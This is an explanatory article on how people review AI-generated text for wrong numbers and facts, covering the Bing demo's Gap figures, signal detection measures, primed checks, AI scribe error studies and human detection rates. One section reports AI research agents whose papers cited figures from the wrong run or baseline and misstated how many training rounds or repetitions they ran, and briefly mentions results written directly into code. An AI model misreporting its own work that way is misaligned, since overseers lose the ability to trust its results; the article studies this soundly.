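# Human review of AI-generated text for numerical and factual errors

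## What is an error review, and how is its success measured?

In human review of AI-generated text, a person (the reviewer) reads what an AI system has written and corrects it before anyone relies on it. Doctors do this with clinical notes, researchers with tables of figures extracted from papers, and analysts with reports. A draft is text or data that an AI system has produced and no person has yet approved. The source record is whatever can settle whether the draft or the reviewer is right, such as the company filing, the patient's chart, the recording or the database.

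A case from February 2023 shows what an error review involves. While Microsoft was presenting a new AI chatbot in its search engine, Bing, an executive, Yusuf Mehdi, asked it for the key takeaways from the clothing company Gap's latest quarterly results. The chatbot gave Gap's operating margin, adjusted for impairment costs, as 5.9%. The correct figure was 3.9%, as Gordon reported in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (2023). The source record is the company's results announcement, in which Gap Inc. (2022) reported adjusted operating income of $156 million on net sales of $4.04 billion. A reviewer would need that announcement to catch the error, because nothing about 5.9% looks odd. The announcement states the 3.9% margin, which the reviewer could also calculate by dividing the income by the sales.

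Microsoft had recorded the Bing demonstration in advance, but it still went out with the wrong figure. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, later found that error and several others. According to his analysis, which the AI Incident Database carries, Bing's cash and inventory figures were wrong for Gap but right for Lululemon, the competitor in the comparison. The correct and incorrect numbers appeared in the same list with nothing to distinguish them. Such errors have continued since the early chatbots. *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* (Moon, 2026) describes a published KPMG paper with the same problem.

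Finding errors like the 5.9% is easily confused with judging whether an AI wrote the text or whether the text is good. *Represented but misread* (2026) sets language models the first of these tasks, but even a perfect score at it would not help with Gap's margin, since everyone watching knew that Bing had written the summary. Mehdi judged quality on the spot, and the South Western Times quoted his verdict in *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*: "Very cool. A massive time savings". This may well have been a fair judgment of layout and readability. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) altered details in scientific manuscripts, for example turning a 2.25× speed-up into a 2.5× one, and measured whether reviewers caught the change separately from the scores they gave. Those reviewers were AI models, but the distinction between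 judging quality and finding errors holds for people too.

An error review is a search for wrong values. A wrong value is a single number, date, dose, name or other discrete fact that disagrees with the source record. Some wrong values appear nowhere in the source, like the 5.9%. Others are misattributed numbers, which appear in the source but describe something else. For example, Bing gave Gap's adjusted gross margin as 37.4%, which is the unadjusted margin in the announcement. The adjusted margin was 38.7%. An omission is information that should be in the draft but is missing. Omissions are hard to count because there is no value on the page for a reviewer to mark.

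### Counting what the reviewer catches

Four quantities describe a review. The draft error rate is the share of values that are wrong before review. The detection rate is the share of those wrong values that the reviewer flags. A false alarm is a correct value that the reviewer flags or changes, and an escaped error is a wrong value that remains after the review.

Suppose a draft contains 1,000 values, 20 of them wrong, for a draft error rate of 2%. A reviewer with a detection rate of 70% catches 14 of the errors and misses 6. She also raises false alarms on 1% of the 980 correct values, or about 10, which brings her total to about 24 flags. If she checks every flag against the source and changes only the wrong values, 6 errors remain. If she changes all 24 values without checking, and corrects the 14 errors but introduces 10 new ones, about 16 errors remain. The review has then reduced the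 number of errors by only about 4, although it caught 70% of them.

The number of errors left after a review depends on how many the text contained as well as on the detection rate. Thomson Reuters described a study of 5,000 annual reports in *XBRL cuts AI errors in reading company filings, study finds*. AI had an error rate of 18.24% when it worked from plain text and 9.19% when it worked from XBRL, a structured data format for filings. At those rates, a reviewer who catches 70% of errors would miss about 55 in 1,000 plain-text values and about 28 in 1,000 XBRL values.

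Terms vary between fields. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures, presented as an AI's work, against tables from company reports. They call the share of wrong figures that a participant accepts "undercorrection", which equals one minus the detection rate, and the share of correct figures that a participant rejects "overcorrection". They also report accuracy, the share of all figures that a participant handles correctly. In the worked example, the reviewer's accuracy is 98.4%, but a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 98%. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, where four of the seven scored figures were wrong, flagging nothing would score 43%. Accuracy figures from drafts with different error rates are therefore not comparable, and for a draft with few errors, accuracy hardly measures the quality of the review.

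### Telling errors apart, and being ready to flag

Two reviewers can have different detection rates because one is better at recognising errors or simply because one flags more values. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that every value arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong values arouse more on average, but the ranges of suspicion for wrong and correct values overlap, so the reviewer must set a threshold and flag whatever lies above it. Sensitivity is how far apart the two ranges are, and response bias is where the threshold sits. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who oversee AI, separating how well they detect faulty outputs from how inclined they are to report them.

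In the simplest version, where both ranges follow normal curves of equal width, the formula for sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, counted in standard deviations. For the reviewer above, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.01) is −2.33, which gives a d′ of about 2.85. Now keep that ability fixed and move only the threshold:

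| Threshold | Correct values flagged, of 980 | Errors caught, of 20 | Errors escaped | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (0.1% false alarms) | 1 | 8 | 12 | 11% |
| As in the example (1%) | 10 | 14 | 6 | 41% |
| Loose (5%) | 49 | 18 | 2 | 73% |

Every row describes the same reviewer with the same ability to detect errors. A study that reported only detection rates would make her look more than twice as good in the last row as in the first. Another reviewer who caught 18 errors with just 10 false alarms would be better at telling errors from correct text (a d′ of about 3.6). The best threshold depends on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms. It is worth making many unnecessary look-ups to catch a wrong drug dose, but perhaps none to catch a wrong page number.

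The theory fits error review a little loosely. In many detection tasks the evidence is in front of the observer, but the evidence against 5.9% was in another document. If a reviewer never looks up a value, it seems about as suspicious when it is wrong as when it is right, and no choice of threshold will help. So a reviewer who detects 70% of errors may have looked up every value and misread some, or may have looked up only 70% of them and made no mistakes, and these two cases need different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise treats the overseer's ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring, and lists badly designed interfaces, too little time, lapses of attention and gaps in training among the obstacles. Low sensitivity is therefore often due to the working arrangement as much as to the person.

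### Planted errors and natural ones

To compute a detection rate, somebody has to know how many errors there were. Researchers have two ways of knowing.

Researchers can plant the errors themselves. The great advantage of these seeded errors is that the researchers know exactly how many there are. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, a study of automatically generated radiotherapy plans, each physics resident checked ten plans, five of which contained an error. The eight residents who worked without a checklist had 40 chances in total to catch an error, and they caught 21. The only remaining problem is errors that were already in the material, because a reviewer who finds one is counted as raising a false alarm unless the researchers look again.

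Half of the plans in the test were faulty, presumably a higher share than in any clinic. Frequent errors give a reviewer good reason to lower the threshold for flagging one. *Represented but misread* calculates that telling an ideal judge that 80% of the texts are AI-written, instead of 20%, should shift the judge's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77, without changing sensitivity. By the same calculation, going from a draft with 2% errors to a test with 50% should shift the log-odds by ln 49, or about 3.9. Real reviewers may respond less than an ideal observer would. When Beck and colleagues made the first three figures all wrong for some participants and all correct for others, it made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the rest. Still, a detection rate from an error-rich test is more likely to overstate how well everyday review works than to understate it.

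Seeded errors may also be too obvious or of the wrong kind. A pooled detection rate depends on the mix of errors the researchers planted. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. A test with ten of each yields 60%, while a test with fifteen easy and five hard yields 75% from the same reviewers. One answer is to copy real errors. Beck and colleagues modelled theirs on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table: the wrong year, the wrong category of emissions, a garbled number, or a figure that broke the definitions shown to participants. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) takes a similar approach to human writing, drawing its categories from published correction articles and creating synthetic errors to match. Copying real errors makes the kinds of error realistic but not their frequency, and correction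 articles contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

The alternative is to have reviewers work on the drafts as they are and have experts decide afterwards what was wrong. This preserves the natural frequency and subtlety of the errors, but any error the experts miss is left out of the error count. If a draft contains 20 errors and the reviewer catches 14, the true detection rate is 70%. If the experts find 16 errors, including 13 of the reviewer's 14, the measured detection rate will be 13 out of 16, or 81%, and the reviewer's other catch will be recorded as a false alarm even though it is a real error. The measured rate is usually too high because errors that are hard for the reviewer to find tend to be hard for the experts too.

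Experts can also disagree about the correct value. Bing gave Lululemon's operating margin as 20.7%. Brereton put the correct figure at 19%, while Gordon cited an adjusted margin of 19.4%. Bing's figure is wrong by either standard, but Brereton might have rejected a draft with 19.4%, which Gordon would have accepted.

### Checking with the answer in view

In an independent check, a person works without seeing the answer that a colleague or a machine has already given. In a primed check, the person sees that answer first and then sets out to confirm it. The distinction comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often checks a dose before the patient receives it. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, use the example of counting pills. In an independent count, the second person counts without knowing the first result, writes the number down,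 and only then compares. Asking "there are twelve here, right?" makes the check a primed one.

Reading an AI draft is normally a primed check, because the reviewer sees the draft's answer before looking at the source. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* saw a sentence that stated the emissions for a given year, followed by the words "according to the AI. Is this correct?" Office review is much the same, without the question. The reviewer reads that Gap's adjusted gross margin was 37.4%, searches the announcement for 37.4, finds it next to the words "gross margin", and accepts it. This kind of search would have exposed the 5.9%, which is nowhere in the document, but it makes the misattributed 37.4% look confirmed. In an independent check, the reviewer would start with a blank for third-quarter adjusted gross margin, fill in 38.7% from the announcement, and then look at the draft. Someone must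 first turn the draft into a list of blanks, and the slower process gives up much of the time the draft was supposed to save, which is presumably why few people work that way.

Pfeiffer and colleagues would like to retire the term "primed check". They define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, and because a reviewer has to read one source first, every check is primed to some degree. Producing a value afresh, by counting or calculating, can be independent. They have a point, and in their terms filling in the blank means producing a value and then comparing it. But an organisation can still choose whether a reviewer sees the draft or the source first, and the two words are useful names for that choice. Pfeiffer and colleagues also distinguish checks from the plausibility review, in which a person compares nothing and relies on professional knowledge. An analyst who followed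 clothing retailers might have doubted Bing's claim that Gap expected sales growth in the low double digits, when the company was expecting a fall, but could not have picked out the 37.4% from such knowledge.

Double checks are rarely independent, even where the rules require it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, describes an observational study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. The study found that primed checks, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, did not significantly reduce medication errors.

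Priming can occur whether the first answer came from a person or a machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, specifically, instead of looking for evidence oneself. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants who thought well of AI let more of its errors through. Such reviewers may look things up less, which reduces sensitivity, or they may have the same doubts as others but be less willing to flag an error, which is a stricter threshold. False alarms help distinguish these explanations, because a stricter threshold should reduce them too.

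Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort when sharing responsibility for a task. Pfeiffer and colleagues describe something similar in hospitals, where double checks can become a mindless routine and each checker relies on the other. Both could happen when two people check an AI draft, if the reviewer trusts the AI and the manager who signs off the draft trusts the reviewer.

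## What factual and numerical errors do AI drafts contain?

How hard an error is to find depends largely on what finding it requires. Careful reading can be enough when the draft contradicts itself. For other errors, the reviewer may need background knowledge or have to look the value up in the source record. To find an omission, the reviewer has to think of something that is not on the page.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* uses a similar scheme to sort errors that researchers planted in newspaper articles. In one altered sentence, a company's group of shops "decreased" from 306 to 693, which any attentive reader can catch. In another, SoftBank buys the chip designer Arm for about 300 million yen instead of the original 3 trillion, which a reader with a rough idea of what such companies cost would notice. A third change, from 24% to 31% in a comparison between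 the EU and the United States on Pfizer's vaccine, could not be detected from the sentence or from general knowledge. Most of the planted errors required background knowledge to detect. The scheme has no category for omissions because the researchers made every error by replacing a word or a number.

AI drafts contain errors of all these kinds. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) collected examples from three commercial ambient scribes, which are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. One doctor proposed a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. The note recorded the splint as applied, which sometimes contradicted the note's own plan. A temperature that a patient had taken at home became 13.7°C, which any clinician would question. Another doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day,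 but the note gave "500mg up to four times daily". This is half the prescribed dose but looks ordinary, so a reviewer can catch the error only by checking the recording. When a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis.

The same error can be easy for one reviewer to spot and hard for another. Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. The doctor who made the call knows at once that no examination took place, but a colleague who reads the note later may not know that the consultation was by telephone.

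### Real numbers in the wrong place

Many wrong values in AI drafts are misattributed numbers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers by AI research agents, which run experiments and write up the results themselves. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open scientific problems. The study lists the agents as astra-6 and sol-5.6 from OpenAI, opus-5.5, opus-5, opus-4.8 and fable-5 from Anthropic, and the open-weight deepseek-v4-pro, kimi-k3 and glm-5.3. All were recent systems when the study appeared in October 2026. The benchmark's organisers had released every agent's working files, so the researchers could trace a number in a paper back to the experiment that produced it.

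A program first extracted the numbers from each paper and searched the agent's result files for values that rounded to the same figure. It ranked the matches by how many words they shared with the sentence or table cell in the paper. An annotator then saw the passage next to the three best matches and could open other files if needed. For example, one paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the annotator labelled it traceable because the files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that occurred 24 times in the files. The best match was a configuration setting, so the annotator labelled the number "wrong source".

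The annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions: 158 were traceable, 45 were settings or extraction mistakes, and 53 were unsupported. Of the unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other six were not in the files, but this does not prove that the agent invented them. Some came from earlier literature, and the agent may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

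The 47 make up 89% of the unsupported numbers, but the researchers had deliberately over-sampled numbers that their automatic checker had matched with confidence. When they weighted the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the share fell to 81%. The weighted figures imply that roughly a quarter to a third of all reported results lacked proper support. This is an average, and the agents varied widely. The checker could confirm 76% of astra-6's numbers and 63% of sol-5.6's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven. These confirmation rates are lower bounds because the checker misses many sound numbers.

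Two annotators labelled the same 48 numbers and agreed on 45. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89, up from 0.75 before one annotator revised four labels to fit the written rules. When that annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, 15 stayed the same and all five changes were towards "wrong source", so the count of misattributed numbers may be slightly low. Both annotators belonged to the research team, although neither saw the checker's verdicts. Their difficulties suggest that an ordinary reviewer, with less time and no ranked list of matches, would struggle more.

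A misattributed number is hard to doubt because it usually comes from a similar measurement, so it tends to have a believable size, the right unit and a sensible number of decimal places. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but that figure belonged to the baseline the method was supposed to beat. Because 0.9992 is a believable fidelity, a physicist checking only for plausibility would miss the error. Another paper reported an error of 0.045 that was actually the standard deviation of a different run.

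Searching the source files for a number can make an error look correct, as it did with Gap's gross margin. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested the rule "accept a number if it appears anywhere in the files", it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, because the files contained so many values that almost any number matched one. Even when the researchers deliberately made numbers wrong by shifting them seven units in the last decimal place, 88% of the altered numbers still matched a value in the files. A reviewer therefore has to check what the number describes, including its row, column and run.

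The benchmark's AI judge found similar errors in the papers' descriptions of methods. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. The judge rarely found open cheating, such as results written directly into the code. These findings come from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, and the share of misattributed numbers could be quite different in other documents, such as market reports.

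### How people's slips differ

People also get numbers wrong, but often in ways that are easier to spot. The researchers behind *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* went through 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 79 concerned numbers:

| Error in the newspaper | Corrections | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value with the same number of digits | 29 | Capital of 30 million yen instead of 35 million |
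| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 instead of June 2021 |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | 2 tons instead of 20,000 tons |
| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel instead of per gallon |

A further 122 corrections, from January 2024 to July 2026, included 45 number errors in similar proportions.

About a third of the number errors in the first set were slips of digits or units, which can make a figure wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. Among 620 wrong answers by language models, drawn from two collections, only one involved digits, units or the Japanese equivalent of a spelling mix-up. When the models got a number wrong, they usually gave another with the same number of digits.

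If that holds for AI drafts in general, a reviewer who judges numbers by whether their size seems plausible will catch fewer errors in them than in a colleague's work. The evidence is thin. Most of the 620 answers come from a 2023 collection in which researchers deliberately induced ChatGPT to make mistakes, and all of them answer questions rather than summarise a source. Readers are also more likely to notice and report a thousandfold error than a small one, so published corrections probably exaggerate how often people make errors that large. AI scribes could still produce absurd values in 2026, as the patient temperature of 13.7°C shows.

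### How the standard changes the error rate

AI scribes also fill inaudible gaps with invented details. When a name was inaudible, one product called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. A doctor relying on that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

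To count such errors, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products and obtained 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June. The patients were actors or invented characters. The products are anonymous and came without version numbers, so nobody outside the companies knows which language models wrote the notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, flagged 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each of these, and GPT-5.4 decided the cases where they disagreed.

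This panel upheld 618 findings, but different searches often found the same error, so there were roughly 265 distinct errors. They appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, 24.8% of notes contained errors. Only 26 of the 618 findings came from the search for notes that contradicted themselves, so a careful reader without the recording would probably miss most of the errors.

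The 31.3% figure depends heavily on what the panel counted as an error. Its instructions were to reject a finding if the note was at all defensible. Fox and colleagues took 115 notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and had the same model, Opus 5, judge them again on the same evidence. This time, the more lenient instruction was to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

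| Reviewing model and instruction | Possible errors upheld, of 1,295 | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Replacing GPT-5.5 with Opus 5 as the reviewer could lower an AI scribe's measured error rate from 55% to 28% of notes, which a hospital might mistake for an improvement in the scribe. With the lenient instruction, nearly every note needs correcting.

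The choice of standard also changes the detection rate, because it determines how many errors there were to catch. Every finding the panel upheld also counted as an error under the lenient instruction. If a doctor corrected 100 of the panel's 134 findings and nothing else, her detection rate would be 75% by the strict standard and 10% by the lenient one.

It is not obvious which standard is right. Two clinicians, one of them an author, judged separate samples without knowing the panel's verdicts. Together they accepted 32 of the 33 findings that the panel had upheld, but also all 13 that it had rejected. They may have applied a standard closer to the lenient one, or they may have tended to agree with any error that somebody pointed out to them, and the study's data cannot show which.

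Counts of wrong values depend less on the reviewing standard than counts of most other errors do. Across the census, the panel upheld 32% of the possible errors in doses and measurements, but only 5% of the complaints about text under the wrong heading. In the sample of 115 notes, the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5% of those heading complaints. Reviewers can check a dose against the recording, but they can reasonably disagree about where a sentence belongs. Still, the panel rejected about two thirds of the possible dose and measurement errors, so any error rate for numbers also needs to come with the standard used.

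### Are omissions harder to find?

In an earlier test of scribes, omissions were the most common error. In Biro and colleagues' *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (2025), medical residents and researchers acted out scripts based on 11 real consultations, and two unnamed commercial scribes generated 44 notes. The residents then checked the notes and found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The researchers submitted the paper in August 2024, so the scribes they tested are now more than two years old.

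Omissions made up only 23% of the findings in the 2026 census, but the strict panel had rejected most possible omissions, often because it thought the missing fact unimportant. In 10 of 40 rejections that Fox and colleagues examined, the panel's reason was that the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Of the notes in the census, 15.4% had an omission, close to the 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a 2024 pilot in which physicians assessed their own AI-drafted notes.

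Biro and colleagues suggest that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to identify. To notice one, a doctor has to recall what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients, whereas an addition is visible on the page. The argument is plausible, but they did not test it. The only known errors were those the residents found, so the study has no detection rate for either kind. If the argument is correct, the residents missed more omissions than additions, and omissions made up an even larger share of the errors than reported.

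The best available evidence suggests otherwise. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which found that AI checkers did little better than chance on omissions, cites an experiment with planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. But Biro and colleagues had in mind physicians who must remember a conversation from earlier in the day to check a consultation note, which the physicians checking these replies did not have to do.

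## How many wrong values does one reviewer catch?

In experiments where researchers know how many errors there are, a single reviewer catches from under a quarter to over four fifths of them. Most of these experiments predate today's AI and had people check other people's work. They give a baseline for judging how well reviewers check AI-generated drafts.

### People checking other people's work

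Peer reviewers of scientific papers catch few errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent them to 607 people who review for the medical journal BMJ. The average reviewer reported 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper, in person or with a self-taught package, helped only slightly. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, later reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

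These errors concerned how a trial was designed and run, so the rate does not apply directly to wrong values. The rate also counts only the errors reviewers reported. They may have noticed more, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without listing the rest. The error they reported most often was biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject one.

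People also miss many errors that occur naturally. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each searched the same 100 trial reports for discrepancies that nothing in the report could explain. They and a senior colleague agreed on 479. Of these, 69 were found by all three scientists, 78 by two, and 299 by only one. The senior colleague added the remaining 33. On average, each scientist found 46% of the agreed discrepancies, and the true rate is lower if all four people missed some.

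Spreadsheet experiments are closer to checking extracted figures, because each planted error is in a particular cell. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight errors and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors and were overconfident about how well they had done. Detection rates for computer programs are often lower. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1997 experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals caught only 23% of the errors planted in software.

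The overall correction rate for a spreadsheet can hide large differences between kinds of error. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors in a small company's expense sheets. Thirteen professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of them, and 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%.

| Kind of error | Number planted | Professionals corrected | Students corrected |
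|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Faulty data entry, such as a number stored as text | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule, such as overtime for an ineligible employee | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical slip, such as a misspelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |

Most professionals thought the clerical slips were irrelevant. Of the other errors, the professionals corrected about 77% and the students about 63%. In an earlier experiment by Howe and Simpkin with nearly the same spreadsheet, students knew that it might contain spelling errors and found 66% of the clerical slips. The low rates in the table therefore reflect which errors participants thought they were looking for at least as much as which errors they could see.

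Correcting an error is also harder than noticing it. When one formula took a figure from the wrong cell of another worksheet, 38% of the professionals corrected it, and another 46% noticed the error but entered another wrong formula. In total, 84% detected the error, more than twice the share who corrected it. A reviewer who can flag a value for someone else to resolve may therefore be more useful than the correction rates suggest.

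Typing figures from paper into a computer is the closest older equivalent to extraction by AI, since every value has a source record to compare it with. In *Preventing human error*, Barchard and Pace (2011) compared visual checking, in which a person looks back and forth between the paper and the screen, with double entry, in which a person types everything a second time and the computer flags the mismatches. They assigned 195 students to visual checking, double entry or no check, and each student entered 30 data sheets. The visually checked data had about 30 times as many errors as the double-entry data and were not significantly better than the unchecked data.

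Those students were checking their own typing, and people may be especially likely to miss their own mistakes. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, instead planted errors in data that participants had not typed. Of 680 entries, an average of 12.42 were still wrong after visual checking, compared with 0.47 after double entry. When the experimenter read the paper sheets aloud while the participant watched the screen, an average of 1.14 errors remained. The experiment had only 38 students, and only seven of them used the read-aloud method. A larger experiment with 412 students, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), also found double entry the most accurate.

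Neither comparison gives a detection rate. Barchard and Pace report the errors that remained, and the poster by Johnson and colleagues does not state how many errors they planted. The visual checkers caught about 38% if there were 20 errors, or about 69% if there were 40. Either way, they missed roughly a dozen errors that most people using double entry found, although both groups had the same paper sheets.

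### Checking figures labelled as an AI's

In a similar task, the 2,784 participants in *Bias in the Loop* checked emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each judged ten figures, one per screen, as correct or incorrect. Beck and colleagues prepared every figure themselves, without AI, which let them decide where the errors would be. The participants were US residents on Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay. After three screens of instructions and two worked examples, they spent about nine minutes on the ten tables.

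Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task, each with two settings, which makes eight combinations. They assigned participants to these at random:

- Participants who marked a figure as incorrect either had to type the correct value or could simply move on.
- The figures on the first three screens were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half the participants learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone received.

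Everyone saw the same figures on the other seven screens, four wrong and three correct, and only these seven counted towards the results. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) published the final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April, with the same main conclusions as the 2025 preprint.

Participants judged about 67% of the seven figures correctly, a modest score given that marking every figure as incorrect would have scored 57%. They caught 82% of garbled numbers, such as those with two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, which belonged to another year or category of emissions. But they caught only 31% of the errors that broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure. Those rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen, required among other things that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

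Beck and colleagues show the overall rates of missed errors and false alarms only in a chart, but their other results allow an estimate. If the four wrong figures were one garbled number, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong category and one that broke the rules, participants caught about 67% of them. Overall accuracy was also about 67%, so they must have wrongly rejected about a third of the correct figures.

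Most of these false alarms came from one table. BlackBerry's report gave two figures for its emissions from purchased electricity: a location-based one, which reflects the area's average power supply, and a market-based one, which reflects the company's contracts. The figure shown to participants was technically correct, but only 21% accepted it. By the same arithmetic, the false-alarm rate on the other two correct figures was roughly 10%.

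Even if a reviewer wrongly flags only about 10% of correct values, most of the flags in a draft with few errors would be false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 values were wrong, a reviewer who catches about 65% of errors would find about 13 of them but also flag about 98 correct values. Reviewers who expect few errors would probably flag fewer values, though.

#### The cost of typing a correction

Participants who had to type the correct value for each figure they flagged flagged fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones and rejected fewer of the correct ones, as signal detection theory predicts for a stricter flagging threshold. Beck and colleagues attribute this to effort, because marking a figure as correct takes one click, while objecting to it means finding and typing another. They suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group flags.

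Yet accuracy was slightly higher when participants had to type a correction, at 68% against 66%. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, the requirement made no difference to accuracy. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, accuracy can stay the same when the detection rate falls only if the false-alarm rate falls by a third more. So the requirement must have discouraged mistaken objections more than justified ones, which laziness alone does not explain well. Perhaps some participants who suspected a figure went back to the table for a better one, found none, and withdrew the objection. If so, the requirement made them check more thoroughly, as well as meaning that objections took more effort.

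Whether an organisation should require reviewers to correct the values they flag depends on the document. In a table of drug doses, losing even a few justified objections could be serious, so it would be safer to let reviewers flag a value without correcting it. In a long draft where false alarms take up most of the follow-up time, requiring a correction could save enough time to justify missing some errors.

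#### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. The more sceptical participants caught more of the wrong figures and were more accurate overall. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity, and the link remained after adjusting for these and for time spent.

The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so at least part of their advantage came from being readier to object. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, a participant who objected more often at random would have been more accurate without being any better at telling right from wrong. In a draft with 2% errors, the same readiness to object would lower accuracy. The result is therefore good evidence that sceptics let fewer errors through, but weaker evidence that they check more carefully.

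The researchers also could not assign people's attitudes towards AI. People who distrust AI may differ from others in ways the survey did not cover, such as their comfort with tables of figures, so making a trusting reviewer more sceptical might not give her the sceptics' detection rate.

The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the people with more favourable views of AI. Beck and colleagues point out that an organisation would get people like these 1,554 if it recruited on such a website without asking about attitudes. They also warn that AI researchers, who tend to think well of AI, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

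#### Bonuses and first impressions

The bonus made no meaningful difference. Participants who could earn it flagged slightly more figures, including correct ones, and were no more accurate. This result may not apply to incentives in general, since the bonus was only £0.75 and nine out of ten people could not win it. Participants may also have been doing their best already. Some told the researchers they found the task interesting or worthwhile, and accuracy varied between tables in a way that random clicking would not produce. A larger bonus would not help people who miss errors because they do not understand the rule.

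Whether the first three figures were wrong or correct did not matter either. Beck and colleagues had expected early errors to make people suspicious and early successes to make them complacent. Participants may have judged each figure on its own, or they may have arrived with opinions about AI that three examples could not change. But nobody told them whether their first answers were right, so a participant who missed the early errors had no reason to lose confidence in the AI. The task was also short, and a reviewer who uses the same system for months and hears about its mistakes from colleagues has much more evidence for judging it.

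The experiment had no group that checked the same figures without the AI label, and none that extracted them from scratch. It therefore shows how well people checked these figures, but not whether they would have done better if they had thought a person had written them.

### AI extraction with a human check

Researchers who combine the results of many medical studies copy details such as patient numbers, doses and outcomes from each published paper into a table. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of AI in six such reviews while they were under way. In one arm, a language model extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other people did all the work. The reviews covered 63 studies and 9,341 data elements. The people who decided which answers were right did not know which arm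 had produced them.

| | AI extraction with human verification | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect elements | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

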